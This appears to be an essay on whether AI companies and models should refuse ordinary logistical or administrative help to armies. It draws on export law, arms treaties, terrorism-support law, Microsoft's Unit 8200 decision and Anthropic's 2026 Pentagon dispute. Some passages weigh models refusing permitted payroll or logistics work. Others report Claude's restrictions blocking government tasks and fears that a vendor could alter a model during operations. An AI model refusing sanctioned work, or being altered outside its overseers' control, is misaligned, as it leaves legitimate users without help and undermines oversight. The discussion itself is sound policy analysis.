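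A European company working for an embargoed force would get different answers. Article 4 wouldn't cover the payroll database and probably wouldn't cover the forecast. It might not cover the fighter schedule either, if the company used an off-the-shelf program. A program specially designed for the fighter would fall under the separate rules on military goods. For Russia, EU sanctions also ban selling business-management software to the government and companies.

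### What carries over to AI models

Foreign armies that get help from a model usually use it online, and American law is unsettled on whether providing that help is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote access to software as an export as long as the supplier transferred no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that view, a Russian depot that only used an American model online would receive no exported item.

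In June 2026 Commerce took the opposite view and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing the EAR's rule on military intelligence. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, as ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) recounts. By then a customer had sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

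Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Commerce's order weak, because someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. It also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Under that theory, detailed instructions for modifying a fighter could need a licence, while help with payroll for its mechanics would not. A rule about answers suits AI better than a rule about access, since a model can refuse one request and answer another. Commerce's order shut out users regardless of what they asked, including a depot clerk and a Canadian lawyer.

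Rules on services avoid the problem because they can apply even when no item crosses a border. The definition of a defense service already works this way, and the Commerce proposal would extend the approach to more ordinary kinds of support. Treasury sanctions on Russia also cover certain cloud-based services. If a government wanted to regulate AI help with an enemy's logistics, these rules would be a better starting point than those on shipping software.

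Most export law works through permission, so it is closer to OpenAI's approval requirement than to a refusal. Officials can approve a sale, reject it or attach conditions, and a company can apply again with better evidence. When a model refuses, the customer has no such process. For the Russian army, though, a licensing rule with a policy of denial is effectively a ban, so the flexibility benefits allies and the many countries that are neither allies nor adversaries.

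A model's refusal, like an export licence requirement, stops help before it is given, whereas an account is usually closed after the user has received the help. But officials can take weeks to decide on a licence, and they have much more information than a model does. Applicants under section 744.21 must disclose everything they know about the military use and users. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decides which organisations to put on the published lists.

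Even officials with these lists can struggle to keep up with buyers who use subsidiaries. In September 2025 Commerce extended its restrictions to many companies owned by listed organisations. That November it suspended the change for a year (Federal Register, 2025), and PRIA's *Report Export Rule Breakers* refers to a later notice that extends the suspension. A model that sees only a spreadsheet is unlikely to work out who owns the firm that sent it. The AI company can at least check the customer's name, address and payment details, so it should apply most of the user test before the conversation starts.

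Some facts, however, appear only in the conversation. Under US guidance, exporters should not ignore "red flags", such as a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product, but they need not investigate customers who raise none. A model could follow the same rule. If someone with an ordinary business account in a third country pastes in the repair records of a Russian tank regiment, the model has information that the account form left out. A payroll table is less likely to reveal the customer, because most armies share ranks such as sergeant.

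## What arms control treaties and embargoes leave out

Arms control means agreements between states to limit the weapons they hold, use or sell. These agreements have covered battleships, missiles, tanks and nerve gas, but hardly ever army trucks, supply depots or the offices that run payroll and call-up. Someone who thinks ordinary military work is harmless could cite this as evidence, reasoning that governments know what makes armies dangerous and evidently don't think it is logistics or administration.

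### Tanks, bridges and storage sites

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a good test of that reasoning, because its members wanted to prevent surprise attacks and large offensives, which need a great deal of supply. The 22 states of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. The treaty limits each bloc to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993). It sets no limit on supply trucks, fuel tankers or unarmed transport helicopters. It also excludes supplies from the weight used to define a tank, so a tracked vehicle with a big enough gun counts if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes without its ammunition, fuel, spare parts, tools and crew.

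Armoured personnel carriers did count, although their main job is transport. The Soviet MT-LB could leave the count if its owner removed the left-hand seats and welded ammunition racks in place, so that it could no longer carry an infantry squad. The negotiators were apparently less concerned about vehicles that carried ammunition than about those that carried infantry.

Limits on supporting equipment are rare, but the treaty set one for bridge-laying vehicles, which carry a bridge and lay it across a river or ditch so that other vehicles can cross. Each bloc could keep 740 of them in active units and had to put the rest in storage. The treaty doesn't explain the limit, but an army that plans to advance across Europe needs far more bridges than one that plans to stay put. Bridge-layers are also easy to recognise, since civilians hardly ever own one. States could still take them out of storage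 at once for civilian use after a flood, as long as they told the others.

The storage rules show that the negotiators understood readiness. Stored tanks had to sit behind a fence with no more than three gates, and a state normally had to give 42 days' notice before removing them. For repairs, though, it could remove up to ten at a time from each site without notice. The treaty thus slowed the return of tanks to service but did not restrict their maintenance.

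The members later set ceilings on troop numbers in a 1992 agreement, which limited US forces in the treaty area to 250,000, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Germany had already promised to cut its forces to 370,000, in a declaration that appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. These limits didn't affect the systems that recruited, paid and posted soldiers.

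The treaty worked well for a while, and by the mid-1990s its members had destroyed about 60,000 heavy weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Russia stopped implementing it in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. The NATO members then suspended it without terminating it, so they could in principle revive it. In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Graef considers that the treaty's collapse effectively ended the conventional arms control that Europe had built up after the Cold War. Russian tanks were still dangerous after the limit on them lapsed, so the fact that trucks never had a limit doesn't show that they are harmless.

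### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) regulates transfers of weapons between countries but does not limit what a state may own. It covers roughly the same five categories as the European treaty, plus warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. States must also control exports of ammunition for these weapons, and of parts "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" them.

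That wording covers a fighter jet shipped disassembled in crates. It probably doesn't cover one replacement pump for a jet already in service, and certainly doesn't cover truck filters or payroll software. The treaty also doesn't apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad for its own use, so it leaves out one of the largest jobs in military logistics, moving an army's tanks to a war.

Article 6 forbids a government to authorise a transfer in three situations:

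- the transfer would break a UN Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo;
- it would break the government's obligations under another treaty;
- the government knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes such as attacks on civilians.

In all other cases, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them to "commit or facilitate" serious violations of the laws of war or human rights, or acts of terrorism or organised crime. The government must also consider whether safeguards would reduce the danger, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

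The word "facilitate" fits logistics well, but governments have to apply the test only to items in the treaty's categories. An unarmed truck isn't in any of them, even if it takes a militia to a village to commit a massacre.

The Arms Trade Treaty doesn't cover hand grenades. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stricter controls, points out that the treaty also omits military explosives, and that states haven't updated its list of weapons since they adopted it. Most of that list comes from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting scheme from 1991. An item's absence from the treaty therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

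Some governments want the Register to include more supporting equipment. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported in February that experts were "again reviewing" proposals to add "force projection and force multiplier equipment", which could plausibly cover transport and refuelling aircraft. The word "again" suggests that earlier attempts failed.

### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

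The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, can cover ordinary materials because its definition of a weapon depends on intended use. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, which waterworks use as a disinfectant, becomes a chemical weapon if an army means to release it over a trench. The permitted purposes include industry, farming and medicine, as well as military uses that don't depend on poisoning people, such as fueling rockets with toxic propellants.

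The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers logistics. It forbids "military preparations" to use chemical weapons and helping anyone do what it bans. Planning truck routes for chlorine shells would very likely break the convention, but the same planning for ordinary shells breaks no arms control treaty.

A purpose test could let AI models distinguish between two requests for the same spreadsheet by what each is for. Such a test works for chemicals because states agreed to ban all use of poison as a weapon. They have never agreed to ban armies from fighting, and the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence. A purpose test for truck parts would have to name something narrower than fighting, such as aggression or attacks on civilians, and most depots would pass it most of the time.

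### When dual-use technology escapes control

The chemical convention shows that dual use alone doesn't make control impossible. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states can agree to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They argue that a treaty has to give each side enough information to catch cheating without revealing too many other secrets, and that two features of a technology affect whether this is possible.

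*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, states need closer inspections to detect a violation. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more inspectors see beyond what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much for states to accept.

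| | Narrow military use | Wide military use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, tanks, combat aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970, motor vehicles: no agreements |

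The paper tests the theory on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. It rates 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The moderate case is modern biotechnology, which is in the dead zone but does have a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no verification system.

The authors did the coding themselves, so the totals are less persuasive than the cases in which one technology changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets still stood on large, well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two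 sides agreed on limits.

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans considered it civilian but couldn't find a way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. A US government report of 1984 warned that inspections could reveal enough to "create an unacceptable risk".

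Relations between the two countries and the quality of their spy satellites were also changing, so the theory isn't the only possible explanation. But it does explain why the two governments could agree about missiles but not about satellites in the same years.

The evidence on vehicles is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe count the motor vehicle as strong support because no treaty limits it, but they describe no attempt to negotiate one, and states may never have wanted to. The category also excludes larger trucks and covers only cars and pickups, which fighters can turn into gun platforms.

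### Logistics software in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe exclude logistics from their study, explaining in an online appendix that railways, ports and general information technology aren't weapons or weapon platforms. A quick coding puts railways in their theory's "dead zone", but they don't count this as evidence for the theory. They think states have little to gain from mutual restraint in such technologies, and that both sides can benefit from competing over them.

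Under this theory, logistics software is a poor candidate for an arms control treaty. A program that forecasts truck parts looks the same at an army depot as at a haulage firm, runs on the same computers, and can be moved from one to the other in an afternoon. To check that an army wasn't using it, foreign inspectors would have to go through the depot's records, which show how much fuel and ammunition the army has and where it is sending them. Few generals would agree to that. They would object even more to an inspection of the payroll system, because inspectors would find the targeting software on the same network.

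Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI in general to end up in the dead zone. They suggest that states regulate the use of such technology instead of its possession, and they accept that states would then respond only after the damage is done.

Unlike a treaty inspector, an AI company can monitor requests to its own servers without entering a military base. It might therefore enforce a limit that states could never verify, though not on models that an army had downloaded. So the theory explains why treaties omit logistics software, but it doesn't show that a company couldn't restrict it.

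### Embargoes

An arms embargo bans supplying a particular country or group, and it usually covers much more than weapons. It is easier to verify because each government has to police only its own exporters, much as it does with national export licences.

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Sudan in July 2018, during a civil war, with Resolution 2428. The embargo covers weapons, ammunition, military vehicles and spare parts, as well as technical, financial and other assistance "related to military activities". Forecasting truck parts for the South Sudanese army would probably count as such assistance, and planning its ammunition routes certainly would. It is less clear whether running its payroll would count, since paying people isn't a specifically military activity.

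Non-lethal equipment was not automatically exempt from the embargo. The 2018 resolution allowed non-lethal military equipment only for humanitarian or protective use, and only if the supplier's government told the UN sanctions committee in advance. An armoured car could qualify if it was meant for an aid convoy, but not for an army patrol. Aid workers, journalists and UN staff could bring in their own helmets and body armour. In 2022 the Council added an exemption for non-lethal equipment that supports the country's peace agreement, and in 2023 it dropped the notice requirement for such supplies. A truck that the army could not receive in 2018 could therefore be acceptable five years later if it supported the peace agreement.

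The European Union's embargo on Myanmar is similar. It bans arms, military vehicles and spare parts, along with technical assistance related to military activities, such as repairs, maintenance and training. In 2018, after the army's campaign against the Rohingya minority, the EU also banned military training and cooperation with Myanmar's armed forces, and banned selling them products on its dual-use list. If the army is the buyer, the EU presumes that any listed product is for military use, so the army can't avoid the ban by promising to use the product for office work.

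An ordinary payroll program isn't on that list. Repairing the army's payroll database might still count as technical assistance, depending on how broadly a national authority reads "military activities". The EU exempts non-lethal equipment for humanitarian or protective use and for EU and UN institution-building programmes, but a national authority has to approve each export beforehand. This is stricter than the original UN rule for South Sudan, which only required notifying the committee.

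### Why states leave logistics out

The embargoes suggest that governments do see supply and maintenance as dangerous when an army they distrust receives them. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, went further. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and forbade any measure of mobilisation. It also cut the civilian staff of the army's administrative services to a tenth of the 1913 level. The conscript call-up system would have broken the treaty, and a program that did the work of the dismissed clerks would at least have defeated the purpose of the staff cut.

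Enforcing such limits was difficult even in defeated Germany. Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery while pretending to do railway work.

Extending treaty limits to logistics and clerical staff faced other obstacles besides verification. Unlike the limits imposed on Germany in 1919, limits negotiated between equals also bind the states that propose them. Every government wants trucks and clerks for its own defence, and often for disaster relief as well. A limit on army trucks would also achieve little, because a government at war can take civilian ones. In September 1914 the French army used Paris taxis to move several thousand soldiers towards the Battle of the Marne. Civilian vehicles can't replace tanks in the same way, which is a good reason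 to limit tanks regardless of how much harm trucks do.

The gaps in arms control are therefore weak evidence about whether logistics is harmful. States have sometimes restricted logistical support, treating spare parts, technical help and even office staff as part of an army's strength, and this gives the argument from logistics some weight. But each restriction applied to a particular army or conflict, and no government has accepted a general ban on helping armies with their supplies or paperwork.

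## Judging the user instead of the task

An AI company could single out particular armies, as arms embargoes do, and build a payroll system for one army while refusing to build an identical one for another. This *user test* fits the moral arguments about unjust wars better than a rule about weapons, because it can treat an aggressor's pay office differently from a defender's. But someone has to decide which armies fail the test and then recognise them when they ask for help.

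### Material support for banned groups

American criminal law already bans otherwise harmless help when it goes to certain groups. Anyone who knowingly gives "material support" to an organisation on the government's list of foreign terrorist groups commits a crime. Material support includes money, lodging, transport, training, expert advice and services, so running such a group's payroll would count. Only medicine and religious materials are exempt.

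In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld this law by six votes to three. The challengers included a human rights organisation, its president (a retired judge) and several groups working for people of Tamil descent. They wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, how to settle disputes under international law and petition the United Nations. They had also planned to teach the Tamil Tigers, who fought for independence from Sri Lanka, how to claim tsunami aid, but the Tigers' military defeat made that pointless. Both the PKK and the Tigers killed people but also did political and humanitarian work, and the challengers wanted to support only the peaceful work.

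Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the crime requires knowledge, not intent, so a supporter who knows that a group is on the list, or that it commits terrorism, is guilty even if she hopes to end its violence. He relied heavily on the argument that support is fungible because it "frees up other resources within the organization that may be put to violent ends". He quoted a State Department official who said that terrorist groups do not separate charitable money from arms money. Roberts also argued that outside help gives a group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit and raise funds, and that the PKK might misuse the lessons by negotiating only to buy time for new attacks.

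The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department without requiring proof that lessons in international law had ever led to an attack. It reasoned that preventing attacks means acting on incomplete evidence.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, doubted that teaching a group to petition the UN frees up resources it could spend on bombs. He thought the legitimacy argument had "no natural stopping place", because speaking up for a group nearly always adds to its legitimacy. For teaching and advocacy, he would have required the supporter to know or intend that the help was likely to further terrorism. Roberts answered that the law has a limit, because it covers only help that people give in coordination with a listed group or under its direction.

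The dissent gives little support to a defender of payroll work, though. Breyer lists "money, food, or computer training" as examples of fungible help, and later adds computer programming. The justices disagreed about whether classes in international law free resources, but none doubted that technical help does.

### From banned groups to armies

Anthropic already has a similar rule for such groups. Its usage policy forbids "material support" for organisations associated with terrorism or violent extremism, but has no equivalent clause for armies. The policy doesn't define "material support", but if the phrase means the same as in the American statute, the policy also forbids helping a terrorist group with its payroll.

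The fungibility argument also applies to armies, since time saved for an army clerk can be spent on the war, just as time saved for a guerrilla can. Roberts even used a state as an example, writing that if training an adversary to resolve disputes could only do good, Congress could not have stopped Americans from training Japan's government during the Second World War.

But fungibility shows only where help may end up, and whether that is bad depends on what the recipient does with its resources. The Court could skip this question because Congress had found the listed groups "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution furthers that conduct. Few people would say that of every army. Americans had a reason not to help wartime Japan because it was their enemy, but that reason doesn't apply to armies in general.

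Suppose an army spends a tenth of its budget on an unjust occupation and the rest on guarding its own borders, and a new payroll system saves it $10 million a year. If the generals distribute the saving in proportion to current spending, the occupation gets $1 million. It gets the full $10 million if the occupation is where money is short, and nothing if the finance ministry takes the saving back. A software supplier usually can't tell which will happen.

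The fungibility argument also doesn't explain why Congress exempted medicine but not food. Donating a thousand dollars' worth of antibiotics frees a thousand dollars for other uses, just as donating the same value of rice does. The exemption must therefore rest on something else, presumably the belief that nobody should withhold treatment from the sick.

The fungibility argument, applied to a state, would rule out supplying food to barracks or bandages to army hospitals. It might also rule out food aid for civilians, because a government that doesn't have to feed its people can buy more shells. Hardly anyone accepts that, and even American export rules on Russia still allow for ordinary food and medicine. A defender of the argument from logistics can add a humanitarian exception, but then has to explain why it covers a conscript's meals and not the wages he uses to feed his children.

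*Holder* therefore supports refusing ordinary help to an organisation so bad that strengthening any part of it is wrong, and some armies have been that bad. The State Department draws up the list of terrorist groups, but a company that wanted to treat armies the same way would need its own list.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's computing services after a dispute about storing audio files, a task any call centre might need. That August, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

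Leaked documents suggested that servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance. The army replied that it follows international law, and later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

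Microsoft had announced in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the article appeared, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. By 25 September the review had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. That day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Microsoft, 2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry, which he didn't name.

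Most of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued. Its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists software, professional services, cloud services and AI tools such as translation among what it still provides. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report, says the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision did "no damage" to the army's operational capabilities.

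Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's finding that Unit 8200 had apparently already moved the recordings off Microsoft's Dutch servers and out of the country within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

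Hossam Nasr, an organiser with the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision an unprecedented win but complained that it affected only a few of one unit's services. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with other products, including some for security and military use. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the final account because nobody had examined the stored data. In August 2026, a year after employees and activists camped at Microsoft's headquarters, organisers still wanted the company to cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

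The protesters want Microsoft to decide based on who the customer is, which would also stop the Israeli army from running its payroll on Azure. Microsoft instead based its decision on how its technology was being used. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that it had refused "in every country around the world" to help with mass surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli defence ministry remained a customer for everything else.

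Microsoft knew who its customer was but never opened the customer's files, to protect customers' privacy. Its review relied on financial statements, emails and other business records, and Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. An AI model, by contrast, can read the spreadsheet it is given but can't tell who sent it.

### Bans by country and ownership

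A company can avoid investigating anyone's conduct by excluding whole countries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban to organisations anywhere in the world that are controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including any that those companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. The Decoder reported that this could affect Chinese technology firms such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

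Anthropic's main reason is that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Such companies might use Claude to build products that end up serving a hostile army. They might also train competing models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. In the announcement, Anthropic also says that AI companies should make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests".

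These restrictions apply even to customers who have done nothing wrong. A toymaker in Singapore with a parent company in Shenzhen can't use Claude for its payroll because of what the Chinese government might one day make it do. That is defensible as a precaution against espionage, but it works badly as a measure of complicity, because it excludes the toymaker and does nothing about an abusive army in a country that Anthropic serves.

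A company can at least look up ownership. A firm whose Chinese parent cuts its stake to 49% falls below the numerical threshold, although the wider wording about control might still cover it.

### Deciding which armies fail

A company that judges armies by their wars has to decide which wars are just, usually during the fighting, while both governments are claiming self-defence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an easy case for most people outside Russia, but Gaza is much more contested. Even within Israeli intelligence, people described Unit 8200's archive both as a way to stop attacks and as a place to find excuses for arrests.

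An army may also be running several operations at once. The same pay office might pay soldiers on a peacekeeping mission and soldiers in an illegal invasion, so refusing to repair its database would affect both. An American company would also have to judge the Pentagon, and it probably wouldn't always be impartial about a customer with 3 million staff.

An army's conduct can change during a contract. The head of Unit 8200 met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, the war in Gaza began in 2023, and Microsoft disabled the services in 2025. Microsoft now plans more thorough human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews to take account of "intervening events". Such reviews help with a cloud service, which a company can switch off, but not with a payroll program a model has already written, because the army keeps the code. A model may also lack information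 about a coup that happened after its training, and its developer can't retrain it every time a government falls.

A dishonest army can conceal its identity by working through a contractor. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule because Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of such firms in Singapore. Anthropic also forbids customers to resell access or pass it on without authorisation, but it would struggle to notice a breach if the work looks like ordinary accounting. Honest contractors can also obscure who the work is for. A payroll firm with 40 clients, one of them a navy, may remove the navy's name from a table before pasting it into the model, to protect the sailors' privacy.

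If the model relies on what users tell it, an army can avoid a refusal by claiming to be a haulage firm. If it guesses from clues such as language, it will sometimes refuse the wrong people. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a question in Russian about truck parts could come from either side of the front.

### What identity checks can establish

AI companies can check some customers before they send a prompt. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. The page doesn't mention asking customers what they will use the model for.

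| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | A real person matches the document | Who employs that person and who will use the answers |
| Business registration number | The organisation exists on an official register | Its clients, and often its ultimate owners |
| Ownership records | Whether a company from a banned country holds a majority | Control by other means, and false records |
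| A statement of end use | What the customer has promised | Whether the promise is true |

Nationality is a poor guide to whom someone works for. A Russian citizen may be an army quartermaster or a dissident in Berlin. Nationality is also hard to check quickly. When the June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect, Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

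The checks also miss many of the most likely military customers. it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy* reports that the identity checks Anthropic introduced in July 2026 apply to personal plans, but not to business accounts or the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software. A military contractor would probably use one of those. Anthropic is introducing separate checks on businesses, but so far only for a few uses.

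Identity checks are better at letting known customers in than at keeping disguised ones out. Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life-science users apply for looser safeguards, which gives those applicants a reason to prove who they are. An army would have the same reason if proving its identity got it more help, but it would have a reason to hide if that got it refused. A company could use the first incentive by refusing all military work except for armies it has approved. But the model would then have to recognise military work, and an army's payroll looks mostly like any other employer's.

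### Neutral rules or human rights conditions

Some people would respond to these difficulties by applying the same rules to every lawful force. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance, for example, covers the task in any country. With neutral rules, a company doesn't have to judge which side of a war is right, and customers know in advance what they can buy. The laws of war treat both sides alike for similar reasons.

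The word "lawful" is the weak point, because nearly every army is lawful under its own country's law. If "lawful" means free of sanctions, the company is relying on governments' judgment of the user. Until governments impose sanctions, a neutral rule would let a model help pay the soldiers of an army that is carrying out a massacre, as long as nobody asks it to help with the killing.

Human rights groups want companies to look at what a military force has done. In May 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in a letter asking Microsoft to publish its investigation's findings and suspend business relationships tied to serious abuses. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a second warning in December, in which another coalition argued that the products Microsoft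 still supplies are probably contributing to violations of international law.

Judging an army by its record is easier than judging its cause. A company can find out whether a unit tortures prisoners without deciding who started the war, and it can cut off that unit while still serving the rest of the army. Laws may also give companies a reason to consider an army's record. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry noted in 2022 that French and German rules on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

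However, the record of an army's conduct depends on how much outsiders can find out. An army with talkative officers and a determined press will seem worse than an equally brutal one that nobody can investigate. Microsoft acted only after journalists had obtained leaked documents. Other suppliers may not answer questions at all. EFF reported that neither Google nor Amazon had given a substantive reply to its letters about the companies' human rights promises.

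For the worst forces, human rights conditions still seem better than strict neutrality, but how much refusal they justify depends on what the evidence covers. To disable Unit 8200's storage, Microsoft needed evidence only about how the unit was using it. Refusing to run the whole army's payroll would require a finding closer to the one Congress made about terrorist groups, that the abuse taints everything the organisation does.

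## Whether the company or the state should set the limits

Voters can remove members of Congress who find that a terrorist group is too tainted for anyone to help, but they don't elect the AI company staff who decide what an army may do with a model. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who should set such limits, first in negotiations and then in two federal courts.

### The contracts of July 2025

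In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes tools meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Because a single agreement covered both logistics and combat, a company willing to do only logistics would have had to add its own limits.

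American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than other customers, and by January 2026 those terms also allowed offensive cyber operations. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without human involvement.

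### "All lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a standard of *all lawful purposes*, under which the law rather than the supplier limits how the department may use a product. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

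Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the ban on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run them and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the bans. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

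The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The phrase refers to the danger that a supplier might tamper with the technology it sells, not to military logistics. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, points out that the label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

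Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, justified the designation in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had criticised the department in the press, and had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

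### Two courts

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition.

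Lin also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. The two bans were therefore "purely contractual", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. He gave two main grounds for the Pentagon's doubts about Claude. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad.

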